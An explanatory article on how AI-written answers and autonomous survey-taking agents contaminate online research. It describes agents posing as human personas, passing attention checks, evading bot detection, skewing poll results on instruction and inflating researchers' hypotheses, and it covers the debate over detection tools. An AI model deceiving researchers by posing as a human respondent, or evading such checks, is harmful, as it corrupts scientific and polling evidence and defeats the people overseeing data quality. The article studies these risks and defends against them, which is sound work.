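# AI-generated text in research data and literature, and the validity of studies of people

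## How model-generated text can enter a study of people

Model-generated text is text written wholly or mainly by a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, regardless of whose name it is submitted under. It has become a problem for research on people because much of that research relies on answers from strangers on the internet. Psychologists, political scientists and public-health researchers post a questionnaire, pay several hundred people to complete it, and treat the replies as evidence of what people think, know or do. They share the data and publish papers about it, and other researchers then pool the papers. A language model can write the replies, some of the data, and the papers.

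Researchers call this contamination, or "LLM pollution". They disagree about how common it is and how much damage it does, partly because they use the same name for very different things: a person who asks a chatbot to tidy a sentence, a program that fills in a whole survey unattended, and a person who never uses a chatbot but answers differently because chatbots exist.

A hypothetical experiment helps show where model-generated text can enter a study. A psychologist wants to know whether people give more to flood relief after reading about one named family than after reading the figures for a whole district. She writes two versions of a news story, and her survey software randomly assigns one to each of 800 adults. Each participant then states how much of a $10 bonus they would donate and explains the decision in a text box. The donation amount is a bounded answer (a choice, a rating or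 an exact value), and the explanation is an open-ended one.

### Where the participants come from and what they earn

The psychologist recruits her 800 adults through a recruitment platform, a service that supplies paid participants for online studies. Her choice of platform largely determines how much anyone will know about the participants.

Prolific, for instance, runs a direct panel: one company recruits the participants, identifies them and tracks them itself. Such companies keep a persistent identity for each member and a record of how that member behaves from study to study. They also check devices and look for odd patterns across the whole pool, as Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out. (One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.)

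A marketplace resells participants from many suppliers and knows less about each of them. Cint, which operates a very large one, draws on more than 800 suppliers with over 4,600 panels among them. Each supplier sends the invitations and decides what to ask its members about themselves, and Cint admits it has no insight into that decision. People arrive by email, by text message or from an "offer wall", a list of rewarded tasks on a website or in an app. If they do not qualify for one survey, software called a router screens them for another (Cint, *Sampling in the digital age*). Cint runs its own checks for duplicates, speed and location, and it lets buyers pick their suppliers. Still, the psychologist could easily receive a participant who came from a phone game through a firm she has never heard of. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon,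 Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermediate type, the hybrid network.

Many older studies used Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a general market for small online jobs. UMass Amherst's *What are online survey platforms?* warns researchers that Amazon did not build it for research on people. Amazon shut it permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Much of the evidence about AI answers therefore describes a closed platform, though the datasets collected there are still in circulation.

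People who take part in online studies are paid little. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues paid Prolific participants £0.75, or five minutes' work at £9 an hour, in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026). Zhang, Walatka and colleagues offered $1 for a survey that took people about eight minutes in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026). MTurk workers earned a few cents a task, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), and the system approved their work automatically if the researcher did nothing for 30 days. On Cint's marketplace, suppliers set the reward, and Cint's *Sample sourcing FAQ* lists loyalty points, gift cards, cash and, in some cases, no reward.

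Paying participants per completed survey rewards speed, and someone who has software answer for them earns the same amount for less of their time. Jost argues in *The Price of Convenience* (2026) that this payment model encourages low-effort answers and also creates the conditions for such substitution.

### From the answers to the meta-analysis

The first entry point is the text box. One participant pastes the question into a chatbot and submits the reply. This is an AI-assisted answer, meaning one that a person submits but uses a language model to produce or reshape. Another participant starts an AI agent, which is software that uses a language model to complete a study in the browser with little or no human input. The agent chooses the donation and also writes the explanation. Both submissions come from ordinary accounts and look like the others.

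Next the psychologist cleans her data. She drops people who finished impossibly fast, failed a question meant to test attention, or typed nonsense. The remaining responses read sensibly, and she keeps them. Lin observes in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) that online researchers relied for two decades on the rule that careful, coherent responses are good data.

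A coherent answer used to be decent evidence that a person was paying attention. Bored participants left blanks or contradicted themselves, and simple programs could click buttons but could not write a relevant sentence about flood relief. Researchers designed their safeguards to handle inattention and misunderstanding, as *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) notes, and did not have an adaptive opponent in mind. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* (2025) describes how open-ended questions served as a filter against bots, but software such as ChatGPT can now answer those automatically too. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an autonomous survey-taker and concluded that equating coherent responses with human ones is "no longer tenable", in an abstract reprinted in DC Sociological Society's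 *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Researchers still have reason to discard incoherent answers, but they can no longer treat coherence as a reason to trust an answer.

Some researchers now look for AI text directly. Reviewers at Pew Research Center read open-ended answers and marked some as "probable AI" because they contained giveaway phrases or were overly formal. AI-written answers without these signs could well remain in the data.

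The psychologist may also use a model herself when cleaning the data, to sort the 800 explanations into themes, translate the Spanish ones, or fill in donations that people left blank. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) describe transcription, translation, cleaning and coding by AI as already widespread. They ask for human validation because results can shift with the prompt or the model version. They worry more about using AI to fill in missing answers, since a language model may extrapolate beyond anything real participants said, by a process that nobody can inspect.

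She then deposits the dataset in a public archive. Each row holds a donation, an explanation and perhaps an age, but no provenance, meaning no verifiable record of who or what produced the answer, and when. If she left out the typing times, anyone who downloads the file cannot repeat even the checks she made. Lin describes a longer loop, in which contaminated answers end up in the training data of future models.

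A model may then draft the paper. This is a separate problem from false participants, because a machine-written paper could be based entirely on genuine answers. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues are concerned about invented details and summaries that omit uncertainty and caveats.

The last stage is the meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies. The psychologist's experiment contributes one effect size and one margin of error, and the people pooling the results may never read any of the explanations from her text box. Meta-analyses also include papers built on open datasets. GRADE Working Group (2026), which develops methods for rating medical evidence, told reviewers that searches drawing on sources such as UK Biobank, a large British health database, now operate in a "considerably noisier environment". It listed formulaic titles, implausible effect sizes and missing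 pre-registration (a public plan filed before the analysis) as warning signs.

### Three routes for contaminated answers

The most widely used classification of how model-generated text enters a study at the first stage, in participants' answers, has three parts. Rilla, Werner and colleagues published it in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (*Nature Communications*, June 2026). The paper was partly a response to their pilot study, in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question.

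Rilla and colleagues use the term "partial mediation" for a participant using a model to help refine or generate answers. The motive may be innocent, such as translating the instructions or improving shaky English, or the participant may want to save effort or earn more. In "full delegation", the participant hands the entire study to an agent, which reads the consent form, clicks through it and answers everything. They place the two on a continuum with no clear cutoff. A flood-study participant who asks a chatbot for one better word is at the partial end, while one who asks it for the whole explanation and then for the donation decision is most of the way to full delegation.

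Spillover involves no machine-written answer at all. People change what they say because of their experience of AI, or because they expect it in the study, and Rilla and colleagues describe three forms:

- Anticipatory spillover: a participant suspects that a chatbot invented the flooded family, and gives less.
- Residual spillover: earlier use of chatbots has altered how someone writes, or has made them avoid phrases that sound like a chatbot.
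- Normative spillover: as AI help becomes ordinary elsewhere, people come to think it acceptable in a study that forbids it.

Normative spillover leads to more AI-assisted answers. Countermeasures can also make the problem worse, because a page full of warnings about bots leads honest participants to expect them.

Rothschild and colleagues classify these cases differently. They also have a category for AI-assisted answering, but they divide delegation into two kinds. In "simple agentic survey completion", a person gives an agent a link to a survey and the agent completes it. In the "ecosystem-embedded" kind, an agent operates inside a managed panel and takes studies there without human involvement.

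| In the flood study | Term | Rilla and colleagues | Rothschild and colleagues | Counts toward p? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A participant has a chatbot write or rework the explanation | AI-assisted answer | Partial mediation | LLM-assisted responding | Yes, if the model materially shaped it |
| Someone gives an agent the survey link | AI agent | Full delegation | Simple agentic completion | Yes |
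| An agent keeps a panel account and takes studies unaided | AI agent | Full delegation | Ecosystem-embedded completion | Yes |
| A participant writes every word but distrusts the story | Spillover | Spillover | No category | No |

The last column refers to the contamination rate, p, which is the share of submissions in a dataset that a model wrote or materially shaped. This rate excludes answers affected only by spillover, which even a perfect authorship test would not flag.

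The distinction between the two kinds of delegation matters because each needs different evidence. Westwood showed that an agent could complete a survey. Rothschild and colleagues argue that to survive in a direct panel, an agent must also build a credible account history and avoid the signals that expose coordinated activity, and nobody tested this in the work they criticise. Their point is fair, but there is a middle case, in which a real person with a genuine, long-standing account opens a study and lets an agent finish it. Their definitions class this as simple completion, yet the agent has the benefit of the person's full history and identity. Running thousands of agents this way would be hard, but a few hundred people could each do it once.

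### What the answers can damage

Researchers judge a study by several kinds of validity, and contamination can harm each in its own way.

Internal validity is the degree to which a difference between the groups comes from the treatment, here the two stories. Suppose the district figures are dull to read, and more of the participants who get them have a chatbot answer. The groups now differ in who answered as well as in what they read. Rilla and colleagues warn that even if agents are spread evenly over both groups, they may respond to the conditions according to patterns from their training data. The idea that a single named victim moves people more than statistics do is well known in psychology, and an agent could reproduce that effect whether or not the 800 adults felt it.

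External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for people and settings beyond the study. Model answers tend to vary less than human ones and to lean toward the norms of Western, educated, rich societies. If the psychologist recruits in six countries, AI-assisted explanations could make the six look more alike than they are. Zhang and colleagues found a similar distortion when they asked people how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Submissions that failed their AI tests had more approving ratings, which raised the MTurk sample's average well above that of people tested in person. AI was probably, but not certainly, the cause, since some of the flagged submissions may have come from humans who pasted text.

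Construct validity is the degree to which a question measures what it is supposed to measure. Aung (2026), in *Generative AI and the changing meaning of survey responses*, notes that surveys assume answers reflect respondents' own knowledge, beliefs and experience. If the experiment included a short quiz on flood risk and participants consulted a chatbot, the score would measure the chatbot's knowledge. Attitude questions have a related weakness, because models shift their answers toward socially approved traits when they infer that someone is evaluating them. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (2026) reviews this pattern, which alone might lead an agent to donate generously.

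### Scripted bots and declared simulations

Concern about fake participants predates language models. A scripted bot follows fixed rules, such as clicking at random or in a pattern, and cannot understand the question. In 2022 two psychologists, Webb and Tangney, reported that humans had supplied less than 3% of the responses in an MTurk sample. Later work cast doubt on the idea that bots were responsible for bad data. Leib Litman and his team showed pictures of everyday objects to MTurk respondents with a history of bad data, and 96% of them used the Indian-English names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* recounts how the team then met such respondents on video and found that they were people, often with little English, trying to earn money. Litman co-founded CloudResearch, which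 sells access to participants. His studies ran from 2018 to 2023, so they provide very little evidence about today's AI agents.

The term "bogus respondent" covers all of these, since it means any person or program that answers insincerely or is ineligible. A count of bogus respondents, or of bots, therefore does not estimate p. Gordon and colleagues found in 2026 that the automated responses they caught looked more like those of traditional bots than those of agents driven by a language model. When the same team ran real agents through the survey, the agents scored at or above the human average on nearly every quality measure, according to Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive.

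Contamination also differs from simulation that researchers do openly. In "silicon sampling", which *Simulating Public Opinion* (2025) compares with older statistical methods, researchers give a model a demographic profile and ask it to answer as such a person might. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues prefer the term "synthetic responses", since no people are sampled. They think these responses can be useful for testing a questionnaire before it goes out, but see serious risks in replacing human participants altogether. The simulated answers may be good or bad, depending on the method, but everyone involved knows where they came from as long as they are labelled. If the psychologist tests her flood survey on 50 simulated people and those rows enter the archive unlabelled, the next person to download the file has a contaminated dataset.

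## The case that AI agents threaten online research as a whole

Most of the alarm about AI agents in surveys goes back to one paper. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that Westwood built and the checks it passed. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the paper in November 2025 and later awarded it the Cozzarelli Prize for behavioural and social sciences, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026).

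His argument has four premises:

1. An AI agent can answer a whole survey coherently, in the character of a particular person.
2. The checks that researchers rely on cannot tell its answers from a person's.
3. Running the agent costs almost nothing.
4. Surveys pay, so people have a reason to run it.

The conclusion is that a coherent answer is no longer evidence that a person gave it. Strictly, the first two premises are enough to support this conclusion. The other two concern whether anyone would bother to use an AI agent to answer.

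Passing a check is evidence that a respondent is human only if people pass more often than agents do. Westwood's agent passed standard attention checks 99.8% of the time. Even if every human passed, a pass would multiply the odds that the respondent was human by only 1/0.998, or about 1.002. But humans do fail these checks, because they get bored. If agents make up 2% of submissions and one person in ten fails, dropping everyone who failed raises the agents' share to about 2.2%.

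This argument does not depend on how many agents there are. If one submission in ten thousand comes from an agent, almost every coherent answer comes from a person, but the researcher knows this because agents are rare, not because the answers are coherent. Westwood writes that he does not contend that agents dominate online panels. In a press release quoted in 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, he said more bluntly, "We can no longer trust that survey responses are coming from real people." His paper supports the narrower claim that a coherent answer is not evidence that a person wrote it.

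### The agent and its tests

The agent has two parts. One reads the survey page and enters the answers, and the other, a language model, chooses them. For the main experiments, Westwood used o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Each run began with a randomly drawn persona specifying age, gender, race, education, income, home state and party, with probabilities based on census estimates. The model also had a record of its earlier answers. One general prompt of about 500 words covered every question and gave no advice on particular ones. Westwood repeated each core experiment 300 times, each with a new persona, for a total of 43,800 evaluations over 139 questions.

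Each persona's answers were consistent with one another. Personas in the lowest income bracket reported an average rent of $591 a month, and those in the highest, $2,154. A persona of an 88-year-old grandmother reported having children but spending no time at children's sports events, because hers had grown up. Open-ended answers about politics varied in content and wording across personas, so a filter for duplicated text would have found little.

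Westwood collected 20 attention-check questions from four published papers. Most test whether a respondent follows an instruction or has understood a passage. In 6,000 trials, the agent made ten errors. It made none on questions about impossible experiences, such as visiting the moon. Another question told humans to type one number and language models to type a different one. The agent always typed the number meant for humans, and so did seven of the nine models Westwood tried.

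Westwood also used "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a language model but nearly impossible for most people, such as writing a program in FORTRAN or reciting the Constitution. Most people would say they can't do them, and the agent said the same in 97.7% of cases. This figure deserves less weight than the 99.8% for attention checks, because he refined his prompt on these tasks and on open-ended questions before finalizing it, but did not adjust it for the attention checks.

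Westwood also reports the agent's weak spots. It got 74.8% of the state capitals right, which he calls unrealistically high for a typical person. It never endorsed two items on the Need for Chaos scale, which measures a wish to tear down the political order, probably because of the model's safety training. Partly as a result, the scale's internal consistency was poor, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.49. Alpha is close to 1 when all the items move together, and researchers usually want it above 0.7. On the Need for Cognition scale, alpha was 0.99, which is suspiciously high.

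Another oddity is in the housing answers, where 94.3% of personas over 65 owned their homes and none under 30 did. Each young renter is believable individually, but a real country would have some young homeowners. Westwood argues only that each completed questionnaire is plausible enough to get past existing filters. He does not claim to have reproduced a population, and he made no side-by-side comparison with a large human sample.

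The 99.8% figure is also narrower than some of the coverage implied. 404 Media, for example, reported that the agent "evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time". To save time, Westwood generated the answers without the part of the agent that operates a browser, so the figure measures how well a language model answers check questions, not how often a complete agent gets through a live survey. Westwood did run the whole system as a demonstration, and it entered data on pages in Qualtrics, a common survey program, that displayed a reCAPTCHA badge. The badge shows that a bot check was present, but not its result. He did not try hidden instructions, which is text in a survey page that software reads but people do not see. Zhang and colleagues later reused his types of question and added hidden instructions and tests of how a respondent operates the page. Westwood's claim that most current detection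 methods are obsolete goes beyond what he tested.

Westwood posted the code that generates and analyses the answers, but withheld the scripts that submit them to Qualtrics on the grounds that people could misuse them. Outsiders can therefore rerun the 6,000 attention-check trials but not the demonstration in the browser. Rothschild and colleagues object that nobody can independently validate the central claims because he withheld his code, which is only partly right.

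Westwood makes a similar complaint about his critics. Gordon and colleagues, whose study Prolific funded, found very few agents on most platforms. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Westwood said he had declined an invitation to collaborate on the study. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake in the outcome and said nobody can verify the findings because the company has not opened its detection tool to outside researchers.

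### Cost, incentive and survival in a panel

Westwood estimates that completing a typical survey costs about five cents with a commercial model and close to nothing with a model run on the user's own computer. At five cents per survey, roughly 97% of a $1.50 payment is profit. He told a conference in July 2026 that he has no background in computer engineering, according to the Taiwan Empirical Survey Data Platform's *Conference Recap* (2026).

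People who want to cheat on surveys may not need to build their own agent. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points to commercial agents such as OpenAI's Operator, which can navigate a website and submit a form, and warns that most research platforms do very little to verify that a member is human. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues have raised the same concern about cheap open agents. People already cheat on surveys for the money. Westwood cites an estimate by Research Defender, a data-quality firm, that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, though that figure is not specific to AI.

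Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, an industry opinion piece, replies that survey fraud is profitable only at scale. A well-run platform allows one account per person and limits how many studies each member receives, and a member who gets caught loses the account and the earnings. The objection is partly convincing, because making $100 a day at $1.45 profit per survey takes about 70 surveys, which a platform that tracks its members would notice. It is less convincing when a genuine panel member lets an agent finish a few surveys a day.

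Westwood anticipated part of Rothschild and colleagues' objection that an agent would also have to survive in a direct panel. He acknowledges that an attacker would have to create or acquire accounts, and that the panel would have to select those accounts for the survey. He replies in a footnote that panels do not seem very good at keeping bad actors out, since cruder bots already get in.

That is a reasonable point about loosely run panels and marketplaces, but we can infer little from it about the best ones. Westwood himself thinks that panels which manage the whole survey can detect fraud better than those which send participants to outside software, where the panel cannot watch them answer. To find out whether agents can survive in a well-run panel, someone would have to enrol them in one and see how long they remained. Rothschild and colleagues call for such research.

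### Shifting a poll on purpose

Westwood stresses two kinds of damage, one of them deliberate. He added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent never to answer negatively about China, then asked it to name America's main military rival. The added sentence cut the share of responses naming China from 86.3% to 11.7%, and 88% then named Russia.

An instruction to favour one party had a similar effect on a question about the 2028 presidential election. The Republican candidate received 38.3% with no instruction, 97.3% with a pro-Republican one and 1% with a pro-Democratic one. The party affiliations the personas reported changed little, so weighting the sample by party would not have removed the distortion.

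Westwood says that a sample consisting entirely of such answers would look absurd. He is concerned that someone could slip a small number into a genuine poll, and he calculates that 10 to 52 of them could have changed who was leading in national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign. He thinks the risk is highest in river sampling, which recruits whoever clicks on an invitation while browsing, and that polls that draw phone numbers or addresses at random are probably immune. He has not given up on online polling, though. At the July conference he named YouGov, which polls an online panel, among the pollsters he still trusts.

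An agent could distort a poll without any malicious instruction, even if someone runs it only to earn the $1.50. When Westwood gave it no partisan directive, it chose the Democratic candidate over the Republican by 18 points, a wider margin than in any recent presidential election. Democrats outnumbered Republicans among the personas by less than ten points. Westwood told the conference that language models fail badly at predicting how people will vote.

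### Confirming the researcher's hypothesis

The other kind of damage occurs when an agent's answers match what the researcher hopes to find. Psychologists already worry about this problem in human participants, who may work out the purpose of a study and give the answers they think the researcher wants, which is called a demand effect.

To test whether agents do something similar, Westwood gave his agent two well-known political science experiments. In one, participants say whether they would support a U.S. military strike on a foreign country. Some read that the country is a democracy, and others that it is not. The hypothesis is that people are less willing to attack a democracy. After the agent answered, Westwood asked it what the study was about. It identified the hypothesis in 84.7% of trials where the country was a democracy and 96.3% of trials where it was not. He then compared its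 answers with those of people in an earlier study by Mummolo and Peterson.

| Support for a U.S. strike | People (Mummolo and Peterson) | Westwood's agent |
|---|---|---|
| On a non-democracy | 50% | 57% |
| On a democracy | 41% | 23% |
| Difference | 9 points | 34 points |

The effect was nearly four times as large in the agent's answers. In the second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the agent exceeded the human result by only about 3 points.

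Westwood argues that the agent infers the hypothesis and conforms to it, but his test does not establish that. Both experiments are famous, and o4-mini may have learned their results in training. Its picture of American opinion may also be too simple, as the missing young homeowners suggest. The agent's correct guesses about the hypothesis don't settle the question, because they came after its answers. A stronger test would use a new experiment with an unpublished hypothesis, or suggest the opposite hypothesis to some of the agents and see whether their answers changed.

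If the agent is recalling published results, it will inflate the effects measured in replications of famous findings but mostly won't distort studies of new questions. If it is inferring the hypothesis, it could distort any study whose purpose a reader could guess.

In either case, errors from agents are harder to tolerate than errors from inattentive people, who add random noise that often makes a real difference between groups look smaller. Agents can make the difference look larger, and a researcher who gets the result she expected has little reason to look for a problem. Westwood told the July conference that agents may also avoid controversy and give neutral answers, so researchers cannot assume that the error always favours their hypothesis.

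In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) go further than Westwood, arguing that agents are already corrupting the information systems through which societies observe themselves. They attribute this to participants trying to earn a few dollars. In their example, a survey about shampoo, an agent can write fluently and at length about a product it has never used. On this view, an answer can be coherent, and even typical of what people say, without being an observation of anything.

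### Reaction-time experiments

Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) disputed that experiments measuring reaction times are safe from bots, in a PNAS letter titled *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* Many psychologists had thought these experiments were safe because a program would have to imitate human perception and movement to the millisecond. The researchers had run a Posner cueing task, in which a cue hints at where a target will appear and the participant responds to the target as fast as possible. Several of their 39 Prolific participants looked to them like bots.

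Van der Stigchel and colleagues examined three features of the timings. Human reaction times have a long tail of slow responses, while the suspects' times followed an almost perfect bell curve. People's times also tend to vary more in conditions where they are slower, and one slow response tends to follow another. The suspects showed neither pattern. For comparison, the researchers simulated bots by drawing random times from a bell curve with a realistic average and spread.

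This was weak evidence. The simulated bots were only random numbers, and the letter included no test of whether a real agent would produce similar timings. The suspicious features also appeared in different participants. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that this may be because bots vary in sophistication, but a group of 39 humans could easily include a few who look odd on some measure.

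Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalysed the data, compared them with offline data from a similar task, and concluded that the concerns were unfounded. Chetverikov also argued that building a bot for a particular task would cost more than it could earn. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had called for routine screening of all online reaction-time data, including published datasets. Chetverikov feared that reviewers would cite the letter to demand such checks from authors.

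In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's team accepted that their markers could not establish the presence of bots. They then presented videos of bots, made by prompting alone, performing three typical behavioural tasks. Another preprint, *An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test*, describes an agent whose timings on a different reaction-time test had human-like features. If prompting is enough, Chetverikov's argument about cost looks much weaker. But the reanalysis still stands, and there is no good evidence that a bot took part in the original experiment. In their own reply to the letter, Westwood and Samuel Frederick returned to surveys and reported an audit that they said showed real and substantial contamination.

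### Calls for new defences

Panizza, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek called for new defences in *Nature* in 2026. Westwood's recommendations begin with the companies that supply participants. He wants them to disclose how often they recheck participants' identities, how many surveys participants may take and how many they have recently taken, how participants have done on quality checks, and whether anyone has reported participants for using AI. He says researchers should treat a company that will not provide this information as high-risk.

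Westwood expects less from cleverer trick questions. New ones may expose particular models for a while, but harder puzzles also screen out people with less education or weaker English. Identity checks can confirm who started a survey but not who finished it. For studies that need high assurance, he suggests recruiting from lists of addresses or voters, so that nobody can simply sign up an agent, or returning to face-to-face interviews and student samples.

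Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the study that Westwood declined to join, told Retraction Watch that going back to in-person interviews alone would be "extremely regressive" because those samples are usually less diverse. Rothschild and colleagues accept that agents pose a risk but object to calling it existential. They fear that researchers will spend heavily on a danger nobody has demonstrated at scale and neglect the other problems that AI creates for surveys.

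## The case that AI agents are rare and careless people do more harm

Rothschild and colleagues submitted their letter to PNAS on February 27, 2026. The journal rejected it on May 22, and they then posted it online unchanged. Two authors disclose ties to Prolific under the title. Andrew Gordon is an employee, and David Rothschild is a former adviser.

Proponents of this view mainly argue that just because agents can spoil a study doesn't mean they often do. For that to happen, a capable agent has to exist, someone has to run it, a platform has to accept its account and keep accepting it, and enough of these accounts have to end up in the same sample. Westwood showed only that a capable agent exists. Litman, the CloudResearch co-founder, told the Association for Psychological Science that having your own agent take your own survey is like robbing a piggy bank, while getting one into a survey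 on a commercial platform is like robbing a vault.

The strongest part of the argument is that an agent needs a credible account history. Even if an agent answered a study flawlessly, the panel could notice that forty accounts opened in the same week were all active at the same hours. The more agents someone runs, the easier they are to spot. A few agents would be harder to spot, but a handful of false answers changes little in an ordinary experiment. The risk is greater in a close election poll, since Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 answers could have changed which candidate led.

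Rothschild and colleagues also criticise the audit in which Westwood and Frederick reported "real and substantial" contamination. Westwood and Frederick did not publish their questionnaire, sampling protocol or analysis. According to the letter, there is also no sign that they first took the usual steps to discourage participants from using AI, so their rate is probably higher than a typical researcher would see. The evidence that such steps work comes from *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), in which Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, including Gordon and Rothschild, found that the steps reduced AI use significantly but did not eliminate it. The objection is fair for researchers who take those steps, but it doesn't help anyone reusing a dataset collected without them.

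The letter ends with a warning about a "massive misallocation of resources" away from the real challenges that AI poses for surveys. It gives no figures on spending and does not name those challenges. Gordon's own research suggests that the money might be better spent on the quality of the human participants.

### Counting agents on ten platforms

In a preregistered study, Gordon and colleagues tried to count AI agents among 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms, which included direct panels, hybrid networks and marketplaces. The study had 13 conditions with 400 respondents in each. They used an automated check for signs that software was operating the browser, with six behavioural indicators as a backup.

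They detected agents in 11–16% of submissions on MTurk and in 1% or less on every other platform. One percent of 400 respondents is four, which is compatible with a true detection rate of about 0.3% to 2.5%, and even the upper end of that range is low. Zhang and colleagues used different tests and found much higher failure rates.

These low percentages cover only agents and leave out people who had a chatbot help with their answers, so they are not estimates of p. Gordon and colleagues did find evidence of such help, especially on open-ended and difficult questions. It was about as common as earlier work would predict if nobody tried to prevent it.

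Even the MTurk detections may have come mostly from scripts rather than language models. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the flagged responses were "low consistency, low comprehension, low honesty", as you would expect from a script that clicks without understanding the question. The team blamed scripted bots because the three AI chatbots it ran through the same survey did far better.

This is a reasonable inference, but it assumes that cheats use agents as good as the ones the researchers ran. Prolific's earlier in-house test gives some reason to doubt that. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports that five agents passed standard attention checks 68% of the time, compared with 86% for people. Only the agent that Prolific's engineers had designed to avoid detection failed them at a significant rate. On paired questions that should get matching answers, the agents' consistency ranged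 from 27% to 91%, so a poor agent's answers can apparently look a lot like a script's.

### Prolific's stake in the result

Prolific funded the study, which used Prolific's own detection tool, and the results favour the kind of panel the company sells. Westwood's objection that outsiders cannot test the tool is more serious, because the whole count depends on that tool.

The evidence for the tool is the in-house test, in which it caught all 125 surveys that agents completed and flagged none of the 124 that people completed. But the 125 surveys came from five agents, each of which took the survey 25 times. Four were commercial products and the fifth was Prolific's own. The repetitions show that the tool catches those five reliably, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would handle an agent built differently.

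The share of respondents that a detector flags has two components:

flagged share = (share of agents × proportion of agents caught) + (share of people × false-positive rate)

The tool's false-positive rate must be low, since it flagged at most 1% of all respondents outside MTurk. Some of those it flagged may have been people. The proportion of agents it catches is less certain. If it catches half of them, a result of 1% could mean that 2% of respondents were agents. Any type of agent that it misses altogether will not affect the result, however many took part.

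Gordon replies that the in-house result "gives us a lot of confidence". The academics on the team told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them for their work. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who studies the integrity of survey data and was not involved in the study, called it "rigorous". In Research Live, Gordon publicly invited Westwood to run his agent against Prolific's checks. Prolific also refunds customers twice the cost of any response in which an agent is detected, according to *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026). The refund gives the company a good reason to keep agents out, but not to look for the ones its tool misses.

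None of this replaces an outside test. Nobody can validate Gordon's count either, by the standard Rothschild and colleagues apply to Westwood's withheld code. CloudResearch, which reports perfect detection in its own tests, has been planning a more convincing trial with researchers at MIT. In the design DeLuca (2026) presented at an industry conference, outsiders submit agents and companies submit detectors. The detectors then classify 500 real people and 500 runs of each agent, and only the MIT judges know which is which. The score gives equal weight to catching agents and to not flagging real people.

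Gordon told Retraction Watch that the study used participants with high approval ratings. If that applied to the main samples and not only to the in-house test, the detection rates may be lower than researchers would find if they recruited without such a filter.

### Better and worse human participants

Gordon and colleagues also scored respondents on seven behavioural measures of quality. Direct panels did better than hybrid networks on nearly all of them, and hybrid networks did better than marketplaces. These differences were several times larger than the effect of agents or of AI-assisted answers.

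If 1% of a sample are AI agents, and their average answer differs from people's by one standard deviation, they shift the overall average by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. People who rush or misread the questions can do more harm, partly because they can make up a large part of a sample.

But the comparison is also somewhat unfair to those who worry more about agents. Quality scores measure attention, comprehension and consistency, and the chatbots in this study scored better than people. Adding a few hundred good agents to a marketplace sample would raise its quality score, even though the data would contain less information about people. The scores can show that careless people are a bigger source of visibly bad data than agents are, but they don't measure how much harm a convincing agent does.

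Bradley writes that, at a 90% quality threshold, a good respondent cost $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces, about nine times as much. The cost of a usable respondent is the price of each respondent divided by the share who meet the standard, so if only one in ten $2 participants meets it, each usable one costs $20. A stricter standard will usually make a weak source look even more expensive, and a seller of direct-panel access published these figures. The ranking has independent support, though. *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, a 2023 comparison by Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, found that participants from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks and give meaningful answers than those from MTurk, Qualtrics or a pool of undergraduates.

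Researchers' own choices can make careless answers more likely. Justin Sulik, a psychologist in Munich, thinks this happened in Webb and Tangney's MTurk study, which found hardly any humans among its respondents. He argues that they paid too little for a long, boring survey, then analysed the raw data, counted people who had not finished, and treated failed attention checks as a sign of bots. He expects 5–10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) conclude in *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers* that researchers, not platforms, are responsible for good data.

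### People who cheat for money

Apart from careless participants, some people lie about who and where they are in order to get paid, and researchers have mistaken them for bots.

In the summer of 2018, researchers using MTurk suddenly began to get gibberish in text boxes and submissions that seemed to come from a lake in Kansas. Some magazines blamed bots. In *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*, Moss recalls how he and his colleagues at CloudResearch tested that explanation by comparing participants who hid their location behind server farms with everyone else. The participants behind server farms gave bad data on every measure. All of them passed the tests for bots, but most failed questions about American culture. A separate team, in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, also traced the problem to people abroad who were masking their location.

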